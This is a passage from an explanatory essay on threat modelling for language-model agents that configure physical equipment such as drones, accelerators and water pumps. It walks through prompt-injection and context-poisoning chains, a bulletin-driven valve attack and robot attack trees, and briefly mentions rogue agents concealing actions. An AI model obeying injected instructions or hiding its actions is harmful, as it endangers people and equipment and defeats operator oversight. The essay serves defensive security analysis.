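# Security threat modelling for language-model agents that configure physical systems

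## How language-model agents come to configure physical equipment

Language-model agents are programs in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses actions and carries them out through other software. Some of these agents now work on operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes. They read sensor data, look for faults, and in some installations write the settings that control how hard a pump runs or how quickly a valve shuts. Security threat modelling means working out in advance who could misuse such a system, how they could do it, and what would stop them.

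Particle accelerators show how agents moved from giving advice to taking action. *Towards Agentic AI on Particle Accelerators* (Sulc, Hellert and colleagues, 2024) proposed agents that would begin with passive monitoring and suggestions to operators, and only later take limited control of non-critical systems. The machines' existing protection for people and equipment would stay independent of the agents. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) presented an agent platform of the same name and its deployment at the Advanced Light Source in California. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Osprey now runs at several accelerators. The platform allows an agent to directly write setpoints, which are the values controllers try to hold. Actual use is narrower. At the Advanced Photon Source near Chicago,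 where Du and most of his co-authors work, the large majority of the deployment only reads data, and the agent acts on the machine only within well-defined measurement procedures.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. A program called the runner assembles a text containing the standing instructions, the task, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a sensor log, fetching a web page or writing a file. The model outputs text that names a tool and its arguments. The runner validates the call, executes it and adds the result to the record. The model then receives the updated text and chooses again, until it indicates that the task is finished or reaches a step limit. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how much physical damage agents can do through industrial controllers, uses the same cycle of action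 and observation.

Two details of this loop matter a great deal for security. The first is that the model receives its instructions and data as a single text. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) distinguishes the prompt template, which holds the instructions, from the data that arrives while the system runs. Software then merges the two before passing them to the model.

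The model's output is also text, which software parses into structured data, code or command lines that other programs can execute. Developers usually build some randomness into how a model picks its words, so the same input can produce different outputs, a property known as non-determinism.

### From a file to a valve

A configuration is the set of stored limits, setpoints, timings and permissions that determine how equipment behaves and that can be changed without altering its program. A configuration file stores these settings as text, typically with a name and a value on each line. Anyone who can edit the file can change what the equipment does, even without programming skill.

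Suppose someone changes a pressure setpoint in a file from 5 bar to 6. The change doesn't affect the water until a loader, the program that carries settings from the file to the equipment, applies it. The loader reads the new version and parses the line. A well-designed loader also checks that the value is a number within an accepted range. The loader then looks up which memory address in the controller holds the setpoint, converts 6 bar into the format of that address (600, for example, if the controller stores pressure in hundredths of a bar), and writes the number there.

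The controller at the other end is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that runs equipment such as pumps, valves and motors. It repeats a short cycle many times a minute or a second, in which it reads the sensors, evaluates the control logic using the stored settings and sends commands to the equipment. On the first cycle after the write, the PLC compares the measured pressure with 6 bar instead of 5, finds the pressure too low and speeds up the pump motor. The pressure rises, and the PLC reads the new value on the next cycle. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards institute, calls this a control loop, made up of a sensor, a controller and an actuator, which is the valve, switch or motor that acts on the process.

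Many sites have no configuration file at this stage. Operators type new setpoints into a control-room screen, and its software writes them to the PLC. Either way, the PLC stores a number at an address, usually with no record of why anyone chose it. An attacker who can get a bad number to that address therefore does not need malicious code on the PLC. NIST lists unauthorised changes to commands or alarm thresholds among the incidents an OT system may face, and warns that they could damage equipment and endanger life.

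*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) documents such a path on a working plant, an air-handling system in South Korea that dries air for a test chamber. The agents changed setpoints on the plant's PLC through a single piece of checking code. For each command, the code checked whether the setpoint was on the list allowed for that run, whether the value was in the permitted range, and whether a person had recently written to the plant. It then applied limits on the size of each step, the total change per hour and over the run, and the waiting time between changes. It wrote the value only after these steps, then read it back from the PLC to confirm it and recorded the command.

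Over 14 live runs, 61 commands reached this layer and it refused 25 of them. Fifteen named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on cumulative change, and one made too large a change in a single step. The agents nevertheless brought the temperature or dew point into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs. Joo and Kim deliberately did not tell the agents which setpoint they could use, so the agents had to find out by being refused. An agent with better instructions would probably be refused less often. None of the runs included an attacker, so they show that a model's commands can reach physical equipment through a check, but not how well the check would hold up against someone trying to get past it.

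### The levels of an industrial site

Engineers commonly describe a site with the Purdue model, which stacks its computers by their distance from the physical process:

- Level 0: sensors, valves, motors.
- Level 1: PLCs and other local controllers.
- Level 2: operator screens and supervisory control for one process or production line.
- Level 3: site-wide systems, such as the historian, a database of past sensor readings.
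- Levels 4 and 5: the office and corporate networks.

The stack is meant to control which machines can communicate with each other. NIST recommends firewall rules that permit connections only between neighbouring levels, so that a machine at level 4 cannot communicate directly with anything at levels 2, 1 or 0. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partner agencies from six other countries, places language models typically at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. It places older machine-learning techniques, such as models that predict when a bearing will fail, typically at levels 0 to 3.

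An agent that writes setpoints does not fit this picture well. It reads tickets, manuals and supplier e-mails, which mostly originate at level 4 or outside the company, and its output goes to level 1. Moving the agent's computer does not solve this. The assistant at Joo and Kim's plant runs on a server beside the equipment, but an assistant in that position could still read a document written far away. Firewalls control connections between machines, but they do not check whether a number sent over a permitted connection came from a sentence in a PDF.

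### RisConFix: a drone whose settings a model repairs in flight

In Joo and Kim's runs, a program started each session, reminded the agent to continue and restored the old setpoint afterwards. *RisConFix* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2025) went further and let a language model correct a drone's configuration during flight, without human involvement. The drone runs ArduPilot, a widely used open-source flight controller. ArduPilot has many adjustable parameters, such as the gains that set how sharply the drone corrects a tilt, and its developers publish a recommended range for each. Some combinations make a drone oscillate or crash even when every value is within its range. Testing cannot find all of these combinations before take-off, so *RisConFix* is meant to correct them in the air.

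The procedure runs as follows.

1. The drone starts a mission with an initial set of parameters and a list of waypoints.
2. A monitor collects flight data over a wireless link and looks for four kinds of trouble. A *deviation* is a distance of more than 10 metres from the planned path for more than ten consecutive readings. A *timeout* means that the drone has almost stopped, moving at under 1 metre per second with less than 0.2 metres of height change, for more than six readings. *Thrust loss* and *crash* depend on warning messages from the flight software, and a crash also requires an impact speed above a set threshold.
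3. When the monitor finds one of these, RisConFix fills in a prompt. The prompt names the type of trouble and lists the adjustable parameters, each with its current value, allowed range and step size. It asks the model to find the likely cause, to propose new values inside the ranges, and to return nothing except those values in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data.
4. RisConFix uploads the values from the reply to the flight controller. One reply that Han and colleagues print changes more than a dozen parameters at once.
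5. Monitoring continues. If the trouble persists, the cycle starts again, up to five times per mission.

The test consisted of flying a mission with each of 1,421 known bad configurations from an earlier study, once with a DeepSeek model doing the repairs and once with a Qwen model. A repair counted as successful if it removed the anomaly and introduced no new one.

| | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
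| Missions passed | 1,419 | 1,210 |
| Passed after at least one repair | 1,380 | 1,171 |
| Passed with no repair needed | 39 | 39 |
| Missions failed | 2 | 211 |
| Success rate as reported | 97% | 82% |
| Average repairs per success | 1.17 | 2.91 |

The reported rates are the number of repaired missions divided by all 1,421 missions, including those that never triggered a repair. DeepSeek succeeded in all 1,380 missions in which a repair took place, and Qwen succeeded in about 85% of them. This gap is large enough to make the choice of model relevant to safety.

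The numbers warrant caution. The drones were very probably simulated, since the prompt refers to a simulation flight and one of the crash messages begins with "SIM". Han and colleagues flew each configuration only once per model, so the results don't show how much the outcome varies between runs. They also flew the full set only with the repair loop switched on, so the table doesn't show how many drones would have recovered without it, although they do note that the vast majority of the configurations led to abnormal flight and that many ended in crashes.

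The fourth step is the most interesting for security. The prompt includes the allowed ranges, which led to better repairs in pilot tests. The published algorithm then passes the model's reply straight to the upload function. If the model returned a value outside its range, no step of RisConFix would reject it, though the flight controller might. Joo and Kim enforce their limits in code, where the model cannot override them.

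### Prompt injection

The only parts of RisConFix's prompt that change are a fault category and a table of numbers, so an outsider has very little room to write sentences. This gives it some protection, probably by accident, against prompt injection, in which text makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. Most agents are more exposed because their input is far less restricted.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker gives instructions to the model directly, for example by typing a request to ignore its earlier instructions into its chat window. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker instead puts the instructions in something the agent will later read, such as a web page, a maintenance ticket or a product manual. Both kinds are possible because the model receives instructions and data as one text. The model has learned to tell them apart most of the time, but no mechanism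 guarantees that it will, whereas a database can guarantee that a customer's name never runs as a command.

*Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents that sense and act on the physical world, describes a closely related attack called context poisoning, in which malicious output from a tool influences the model's behaviour. The survey places trust boundaries at the agent's inputs, its tools and its exchanges with other agents. A trust boundary is where data passes between parts of a system that deserve different degrees of trust.

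A bulletin that orders the agent to overwrite a setting is an injection, but one that only gives a wrong figure for a recommended setting is not, because it contains no instruction to the model. An agent that believed the wrong figure would be making the mistake a trusting engineer might make. An attacker who can edit the document can use either method or combine them.

Reading outside documents and changing plant settings used to be separate tasks. Anybody could open a supplier's notice, but changing a setpoint took a login, access to the right screen and some idea of what the number meant. An engineer read the notice, decided whether it applied, and perhaps called the supplier. This was slow, and engineers do get fooled, but text in a notice could not become a setting unless a person with authority over the plant chose to make it one. An agent with both a document reader and a write tool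 can do both tasks itself. An attacker then needs no password for the plant, only a way to influence how the agent uses the access it already has.

### What a threat model is

A threat model is a structured account of what an organisation wants to protect, who might attack it and how, and what the organisation does about each threat. Practitioners often build one by answering four questions.

To answer *What are we building?*, a team describes the parts of the system, the data that moves between them and the trust boundaries that the data crosses. For an agent, this description has to include every source of text the agent reads, and there are more of these than most teams expect.

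To answer "What can go wrong?", the team lists threats and must state what the attacker can already do in each one. It will recommend quite different defences if it assumes the attacker can rewrite the PLC's program than if it assumes the attacker can only send e-mail.

To deal with a threat, the team can remove the risky feature, add a control, pass the risk to someone else or accept it. In a physical plant, the control may be a mechanical device, such as a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure regardless of the configuration. Engineers call this independent protection.

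Answering *Did we do it well?* requires evidence, from tests or experience, that the controls work. It is the hardest of the four questions to answer about an agent, because one successful test of a non-deterministic program is weak evidence about the next run.

### An invented pumping station

An invented example gives these questions something to work on. A water company uses an agent at one of its pumping stations. The agent reads sensor logs, maintenance tickets and bulletins from equipment suppliers, and it writes a short configuration file, which a loader passes to the station's PLC:

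```
pressure_setpoint_bar:     6
valve_closing_time_s:     20
high_pressure_alarm_bar:   9
```

The PLC runs the pumps to hold the pressure at 6 bar and takes 20 seconds to close the main valve. If the pressure reaches 9 bar, an alarm sounds in the control room. The valve controller's accepted range of closing times, 1 to 60 seconds, and the pipe's pressure rating, 16 bar, are not in the file.

All three lines can do harm. A higher setpoint strains the pipe directly, and a higher alarm threshold hides the strain from the operators. The danger of the closing time is less obvious. Moving water has momentum, so a valve that shuts too fast sends a surge of pressure back along the pipe, yet the device accepts a closing time of 1 second just as it accepts one of 20.

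The attacker can alter only one supplier bulletin. They have no login at the water company and cannot change the file, the loader, the PLC, the sensor logs, the tickets or the agent's standing instructions. The attack succeeds only if the agent reads the bulletin and writes a harmful value because of it, the loader and the valve's controller accept that value, and any person who reviews the change lets it through. Even then, the attack fails if something in the pipework prevents the harm in time.

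Specialists disagree about which of these links a threat model should rely on, and they hold four broad views. The first is that existing methods, such as data flow diagrams and the STRIDE checklist of threat types, are adequate once the team adds the agent and everything it reads to the diagram. The second is that a language model breaks the assumptions behind those methods, especially that a component behaves predictably and keeps instructions separate from data, so the assumptions need replacing. The third is that the team should treat the model as already under the attacker's control and rely on fixed rules outside it to limit what it can write. The fourth is that the model should have no part in safety decisions beyond advising, while people decide and independent protection guards the pipe.

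## The view that existing threat modelling methods can be extended

People who want to extend the existing methods argue that a language model is one more component that the team shouldn't trust, with its own catalogue of attacks, as databases and web browsers have. They say it needs the same treatment as a web server that takes in text from strangers. Security analysts mark where the text enters, list what it could do there, and put a check between the entry point and anything valuable.

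The argument is especially strong for physical equipment, because much of what can go wrong at a pumping station has little to do with the model. An intruder can steal the loader's password or feed false readings to the PLC whether an agent or an engineer wrote the configuration. A team that studies only the agent may examine prompt injection but overlook the network link. A diagram of the whole station lets the same people examine both. The approach is also used for medical devices, whose failures can injure people. *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, builds on the same four questions and on data flow diagrams.

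### From a diagram to a list of threats

A data flow diagram shows a system as four kinds of element. External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, processes are programs that do something with data, data stores hold data at rest, and data flows carry it from one place to another. The team then draws its trust boundaries as lines across the picture. If the water company rents its language model from a cloud provider, a simple diagram of the pumping station looks like this:

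```
OUTSIDE              |  COMPANY NETWORK                            |  CONTROL NETWORK
                     |                                             |
supplier website <---|-> runner --> configuration file --> loader -|-> PLC --> pumps, valve
cloud model <--------|-> runner                                    |
                     |   runner <-- maintenance tickets            |
                     |   runner <-- sensor logs <------------------|-- PLC
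```

The diagram splits the agent into the runner, which belongs to the company, and the model, which does not. A single box for the agent would hide where the model's text becomes a command.

The threats come from STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist whose name is made up of the initials of six threat types.

| Threat type | Meaning | Example at the pumping station |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Posing as someone or something else | A fake supplier website serves the bulletin |
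| Tampering | Changing data or code without permission | An intruder edits the valve's closing time in the file |
| Repudiation | Denying an action when no record can settle the matter | No log shows which bulletin led to a new setpoint |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to people who should not have it | The agent sends the station's settings to an outsider |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | An enormous document keeps the agent busy for hours |
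| Elevation of privilege | Gaining powers that nobody granted | The writer of a bulletin gains the agent's power to change settings |

The analysis then goes as follows.

1. Draw the elements and flows in enough detail that every program able to change a setting has its own box.
2. Mark the trust boundaries and list each flow that crosses one.
3. Go through the six threat types at each crossing. For each, write down a concrete way it could happen or a reason why it cannot.
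4. Trace chains by following each threat through the later elements until something stops it or it reaches the equipment.
5. Choose a control for each threat, or accept the risk.

The fourth step matters most for an agent. A changed sentence in a supplier's bulletin looks minor where it enters the system, since the company doesn't own the bulletin and loses nothing when someone alters it. The analyst sees the danger only by tracing the sentence into the prompt, then to the setting the agent produces, and then to the valve.

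Analysts apply STRIDE in two ways. In STRIDE per element, they examine each box and arrow separately and consider only the threat types relevant to that kind of element. All six types apply to processes. Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to both data flows and data stores, and repudiation also applies to data stores. Spoofing and repudiation apply to external entities. In STRIDE per interaction, analysts examine each data flow together with its sender and receiver, and usually concentrate on flows that cross a boundary.

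The choice affects what the team notices at the station. With STRIDE per element, the team will certainly examine the configuration file, because it is a data store, but with STRIDE per interaction they could miss it, because the file and the runner are on the same side of the boundary. STRIDE per interaction is better for the bulletin, because it pairs the altered text with the program that will act on it, whereas STRIDE per element lists "tampering" against the flow and the runner's powers on a different line. A careful team would probably work by interaction and then check every data store separately.

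### Catalogues of known attacks

An analyst can't learn from six general words that a picture can contain instructions for a language model, so teams consult catalogues for threats that specific. MITRE publishes two of the main ones. ATT&CK lists techniques that intruders use against computers and networks, and ATLAS covers attacks on machine-learning systems. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in applications built on language models.

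The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) is the current edition. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists its ten risks in order. The first five are prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain weaknesses, and poisoned data or models. The other five are unbounded consumption (use of the model without limits on cost or load), misinformation, exposure of hidden context such as the model's standing instructions, flaws in the numerical indexes that some applications use to look up documents, and improper output handling. Excessive agency means that an application gives its model more functions, permissions or freedom than the job requires. Improper output handling means that other software accepts the model's output without checking it.

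OWASP's ranking of LLM risks combines expert opinion with incident data, which sometimes conflict. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had counted only recorded incidents. OWASP says teams work hard to prevent injection, so few successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers rarely tried. A high rank is still a good reason to consider an attack, even though it is a poor estimate of how often the attack happens.

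The ranking also suits office software better than pumps. Improper output handling has fallen from fifth in the 2025 edition to tenth, but at the pumping station it would mean a loader that writes a closing time of 1 second because the agent specified it, which is about the worst thing that could happen there.

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced OWASP's separate list for agents, with short descriptions. The examples here apply the list's ten entries to the water company.

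| Risk | What it could mean for the water company |
|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Text in a bulletin gives the agent a different aim |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses its permitted write tool to set a harmful value |
| Identity and privilege abuse | A leaked password lets the agent reach a second station |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A plug-in for reading PDFs contains malicious code |
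| Unexpected code execution | Text from a ticket ends up running as a program |
| Memory and context poisoning | A false note in the agent's memory affects next month's settings |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | The agent believes a forged message from another agent |
| Cascading failures | One false reading sets off a series of automatic changes |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades an engineer to approve a bad change |
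| Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it is doing, without any attacker |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a real incident for six of the ten entries on their list, and all six incidents involved office or software tools. The list is still useful for a plant, mainly because it includes threats that are easy to miss with STRIDE. For example, an engineer might approve a bad change after reading a polished explanation, which isn't obviously spoofing or tampering.

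*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer catalogue of more than thirty attack techniques against agents, grouped into manipulated input, compromised models, attacks on systems and privacy, and flaws in the protocols that agents use to communicate. A station doesn't need a separate control for each technique, because many arrive by the same route and can be addressed by the same control.

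### A ground robot with a model in the cloud

*From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) applies this kind of analysis to a machine that moves. The paper presents its work as an application of STRIDE and data flow diagrams, not as a new method, so it is a good example of what the existing tools can do. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) had already combined the same kinds of threat in a study of medical software.

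The system has a single ground robot. A nearby computer, the edge server, collects sensor data and assembles prompts for a language model in a provider's cloud. The model produces plans, which the edge server turns into commands. A separate camera watches the work area, and both the edge server and the cloud model can consult outside services, such as maps or weather.

Nagaraja and colleagues draw one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. Everything else is outside, including the model. They then examine six places where data or physical effects cross a boundary:

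- between the user and the edge server, where instructions go in and status reports come out
- between the edge server and the cloud model
- from the external camera to the edge server
- between outside services and the planning process, either directly or through the cloud model
- between the edge server and the robot, over a wireless link
- between the robot and its surroundings

The analysis examines interactions and uses the per-element rules to decide which threat types apply to each sender and receiver. This saves a lot of effort, because the detailed diagram has 5 external entities, 6 processes, 26 data flows and 3 data stores, and a full analysis by element would have covered 136 combinations of element and threat type. The six crossings contain 14 of the 26 flows.

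Security analysts usually aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Nagaraja and colleagues add safe physical behaviour to these goals and list it first. They also treat the model as an untrusted adviser whose output may be unsafe or wrong even when nobody has attacked it. This makes it easier to keep the existing methods, because the analysis then does not depend on any claim about the model's reliability.

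The attackers in the threat model include someone on the network, a malicious or compromised outside service, someone who manipulates a camera's view, a malicious or careless user, and someone who can insert hardware into the robot. None can run privileged code at the start, but they can combine their abilities.

For each crossing, the study looks for three categories of threat. Conventional cyber threats, such as stolen passwords and altered network traffic, come from ATT&CK. Adversarial threats, such as images that fool a vision system, come from ATLAS, and conversational threats, such as prompt injection, come from the 2025 OWASP list.

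The main finding is that threats in these categories occur at the same crossings. On the wireless link, an attacker can alter a command in transit, disturb the sensor data so that the vision software misjudges an object, or let written text from the robot's surroundings reach the language model. Three specialist teams working from separate checklists would each see only part of this. The study also finds that all its repudiation threats arise because no component keeps tamper-evident logs. Without such logs, nobody could establish after an accident whether the operator, the model, a sensor or the network had caused it.

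Nagaraja and colleagues then trace three chains from an outside attacker to dangerous movement.

The shortest attack chain begins when a user submits a harmful instruction. The edge server checks the instruction's form but cannot judge its intent, so it adds the instruction to the prompt along with the safety rules. If the model follows the instruction instead of the rules, it returns an unsafe plan in the correct format, and the edge server converts the plan into commands. No component between the user and the robot independently checks whether the plan is safe. An attack tree, a diagram that breaks an attack into the conditions it needs, shows that the attacker must get the instruction into the prompt, get an unsafe plan from the model, and have that plan reach the robot without an adequate check, so preventing any one of these stops the attack.

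Another attack chain starts when an attacker places something, such as a sign, in front of the external camera. The vision software adds a written description of the scene to the prompt, where the model may treat the attacker's words as an instruction. Because the system uses the same language for scene descriptions and instructions, the image can change the whole plan, whereas in an ordinary vision system it would only cause an object to be misidentified.

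The last chain goes through an outside service that the cloud model queries while planning. An attacker who controls the service can put instructions in its answer. The exchange takes place entirely on the provider's side, so the edge server has no record of the query and cannot inspect the answer. The system's owner cannot see or control the outside text that enters this way. The pumping station would have the same gap if the company let its cloud model search the web for bulletins instead of having the runner fetch them.

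Any of the three can also outlast the original attack. If the harmful text is stored in the edge server's memory of past sessions, it reappears whenever the server builds a prompt from that memory.

The study excludes poisoned training data and other attacks on the model's supply chain, because the robot's owner does not control them. It also excludes groups of robots and attackers who start with privileged access or have the resources of a state. Nagaraja and colleagues link each chain to at least one published attack, but they do not estimate how likely any chain is, and they leave tests on a physical robot to later work. The safety check is missing partly because of the design they chose to analyse. Joo and Kim's air-handling plant had a layer of code that refused 25 of 61 commands, so the first chain would have faced a check there. The diagram is useful because it shows where such a layer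 has to go.

### How much the extended methods find

It is easier to show that experts can find threats with a method than to show that ordinary teams will. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three extended methods on a real product at a small company. The product uses a language model to help read customers' e-mails and PDF attachments, and it produces market reports. It has no physical equipment, but it is exposed to outside documents much as the pumping station is.

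They compared the results with the ten risks in the 2025 OWASP list, one of which did not apply to the product.

| Method | Prompt injection found? | Risks found, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| AI-as-a-Service framework, based on STRIDE | No | 3 |
| ADMIn, based on attacks on datasets, models and inputs | Yes | 4 |
| ThreatFinderAI, a software tool that draws on ATLAS and another OWASP catalogue | Yes | 4 |

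All three methods found information disclosure, poisoning and unbounded consumption, but none found excessive agency, improper output handling or supply chain risks. This is a poor result for anyone planning to use the methods on an agent that writes settings, because excessive agency and improper output handling allow bad text to produce harmful settings.

The study covers only one product, and the researchers had to decide which findings matched which OWASP risk. Seven of the company's developers rated the methods from a written report, without applying any of them. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener", which suggests that a team can learn something new from even an imperfect method.

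Nagaraja and colleagues did find improper output handling and excessive agency, both at the link between the edge server and the robot. They had the OWASP list at hand, so their success is not independent evidence that STRIDE leads analysts to these risks. Taken together, the two studies suggest that teams can use the diagram to decide where to look, but that what they find there depends largely on the catalogue. This favours extension, because adding entries to a catalogue is easy. It also means the method will be weakest against attacks that nobody has catalogued yet.

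Better evidence comes from software flaws that had already been published. In *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the code around the model in OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a user's own computer. They drew its data flow diagram and identified three main trust boundaries: where user input enters, where the agent hands work to its tools, and where it contacts the network. At each boundary, they asked which data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between the two.

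They derived five categories of weakness from the answers and wrote rules for two programs that search source code for flaws. They based the rules on 229 published OpenClaw flaws and tested them on 217 others that they collected after finishing the rules. The share of these flaws that one program found rose from 21.7% with its standard rules to 66.8% with the new ones, and the other program's share rose from 13.8% to 75.1%.

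These gains are large, but they are not due to STRIDE alone. The rules also drew on earlier flaws in the same product, and a first trial on live code produced so many warnings that people had to sort them by hand. Zhang and colleagues left denial of service and repudiation out of the test, along with any failure that depends on the model's judgement, such as believing a false bulletin. Their work supports the claim that an agent's ordinary code has ordinary weaknesses, which existing methods can organise well.

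Other researchers have changed the checklist itself. *STRIDE-AI* (2026) redefines the existing categories so that tampering includes corrupting a model's training data, and elevation of privilege includes jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety rules. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds threats specific to agents and uses language models to analyse the diagrams automatically.

Threat labels are not yet consistent. Nagaraja and colleagues classify jailbreaking as tampering, while *STRIDE-AI* classifies it as elevation of privilege. The difference can matter because teams tend to choose controls by threat type, such as signatures and integrity checks for tampering and tighter permissions for elevation of privilege. A supplier's signature does not protect against a false figure that was already in the bulletin when the supplier signed it, whereas tighter permissions limit the damage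 wherever the figure came from.

### CPSTRIDE and the physical process

An ordinary data flow diagram of the pumping station could end at the PLC, because the next step moves water rather than data. Nagaraja and colleagues handle this by drawing the robot's surroundings as an external entity. CPSTRIDE instead changes the diagram itself. It extends STRIDE to cyber-physical systems, in which computers monitor and control a physical process. *CPSTRIDE* (Elleman and Hale, 2025) first applied the method to industrial 3D printing. *LLM-Assisted CPSTRIDE Threat Modeling for Critical Water Infrastructure* (Elleman, Christian and Hale, 2026) then used it on a model of a drinking-water treatment plant.

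CPSTRIDE keeps the familiar steps but lets stores and flows consist of material or energy as well as data, so a water tank is a store and electricity is a flow. It also adds two kinds of element, links and devices. A link is a path along which something can flow, such as a pipe or a radio frequency. A device is a physical thing that makes a process or a store possible, such as a pump, a sensor or a tank. CPSTRIDE marks each element as cyber, physical or both.

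There are still six security properties, but their meanings are broader. Authentication becomes authenticity, which covers materials as well as people and data, so a delivery of counterfeit chemicals counts as spoofing. Confidentiality becomes containment, or keeping data, material or energy from leaving without permission. The matching threat, information disclosure, becomes interception and includes the diversion of water. The other properties, including integrity and availability, also extend to physical things, and tampering includes sabotage with a wrench.

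This helps with attacks that don't use a network. Elleman and colleagues describe an intruder who changed the chemical settings on site at a treatment plant in Chatsworth, Georgia, in 2013, affecting about 400 residents. A threat model that considered only data arriving over the network would have missed this intruder. A water company also has to consider some attackers that the robot study excludes, since a state-backed group forced a Pennsylvania water authority to switch to manual operation.

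The extra coverage takes time. In ordinary STRIDE, only some threat types apply to each element, but in CPSTRIDE every type can apply to every element. The treatment plant has 91 elements, which gives 546 combinations of element and threat type. Elleman and Hale list the added complexity as a limitation of the framework, along with uncertainty about what some threats mean for some elements. For example, a team has to work out what repudiation would mean for a pipe.

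To cope with the volume, Elleman and colleagues had a Claude model fill in the table over ten rounds of conversation. Two attempts to describe the plant in a structured format failed because the model had copied inconsistencies from the researchers' specification. The final table includes threats from flying and underwater drones to 53 elements, or 58% of the total. The researchers think ordinary STRIDE would probably miss these threats, but they do not report a separate STRIDE analysis of the same plant, so the figure is an informed guess. The study concentrates on drones and does not include an agent that writes settings, so a company with such an agent would need to combine CPSTRIDE with the catalogues for language models.

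### The pumping station's threat table

The table for the station is organised mainly by interaction. It adds the configuration file as a data store and the pipe as a link in CPSTRIDE's sense. The last column refers to the attacker from the worked example, who can alter one supplier bulletin and nothing else.

| Crossing or element | What could go wrong | Possible controls | Can the bulletin's attacker cause it? |
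|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's bulletin to runner (inbound flow) | Tampering: the text contains an instruction or a false figure. Spoofing: a fake website serves the bulletin. | Fetch only from known addresses; verify the supplier's signature | Tampering, yes |
| Runner to cloud model (outbound message) | Information disclosure: logs and settings leave the company. | Send only what the task needs | No |
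| Cloud model to runner | Tampering: a correctly formatted reply contains a harmful value. Elevation of privilege: the reply calls a tool that the task does not need. | Check every value; offer only the necessary tools | Yes, through the bulletin |
| Runner to outside websites (outbound message) | Information disclosure: the runner includes station data in a request. | Fixed list of addresses; no free text in requests | Yes, through the bulletin |
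| Configuration file (data store) | Tampering: an intruder edits a value. Repudiation: nobody can tell which source led to a value. Denial of service: the file disappears. | Let only the runner write; record the source of each value; keep the last good version | Only by influencing the runner |
| Loader to PLC | Tampering: a value arrives that the device accepts but the pipe cannot withstand. Spoofing: another computer poses as the loader. | Set limits for this particular pipe; authenticate the loader | The harmful value, yes |
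| PLC to sensor logs to runner | Tampering: false readings hide a problem or suggest a needless change. | Compare independent sensors | No |
| Valve to pipe (physical link) | Denial of service: a pressure surge breaks the pipe. | Relief valve or other independent protection | Yes, if every earlier control fails |

The last column is the most useful part because it separates protections that are good practice in general from those that would stop this attacker. A password on the loader and a check on who can edit the file are both worth having, but neither would stop an attacker whose text reaches the valve through programs that already have permission. The rows for outbound messages show that the same bulletin could also make the agent reveal the station's settings without changing any of them, a danger that a team thinking only about burst pipes could easily miss.

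The table is much less useful for judging the size of a threat. In the loader's row, reducing a closing time from 20 seconds to 19 and reducing it from 20 to 1 both count as "tampering". To tell them apart, the team needs someone who knows the length of the pipe and the speed of the water. The control "set limits for this particular pipe" leaves out the hard part, which is choosing the limits.

The diagram also cannot show how likely a threat is. *STRIDE-AI* ends with a risk score for each threat, but scoring requires an estimate of how often the model would treat a false bulletin as true. Elleman and colleagues cite earlier work on water systems that found the same weakness in STRIDE even when analysts combined it with DREAD, a scheme for scoring threats. The rows also remain valid only while the boundaries stay where the team drew them, and critics doubt that they will for agents that take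 on new tools while running.

Two competent teams could therefore agree on every row and still spend the money differently. One might narrow the range of closing times that the loader accepts, which is cheap and takes an afternoon if an engineer knows the right limit. The other might doubt that anyone will update the limit when the pipework changes, and buy a relief valve instead.

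## The view that language models break the assumptions of those methods

People who hold this view usually accept that a diagram of the pumping station is worth drawing, but they object that the threat table relies on software behaving in ways that a language model does not. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) argue in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* that most security frameworks assume predictable control flow, firm trust boundaries, no memory between runs, and recognisably hostile input. They say that groups of cooperating agents satisfy none of these conditions.

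For a single agent that writes settings, five assumptions matter most:

- Software can tell instructions from data.
- The designers know where data will flow.
- An authenticated request expresses what its sender wants.
- A component behaves the same way until someone changes it.
- The same input produces the same output.

### Instructions and data

An analyst who writes "check the input" beside a data flow assumes that a program can recognise text that doesn't belong there. That works for a pressure reading, which must be a number in a certain range, but it works badly for a supplier's bulletin, which is full of legitimate instructions. A filter that removed every instruction would make the bulletin useless, because it would remove those the water company wants the agent to read, such as "Never close this valve in under 15 seconds".

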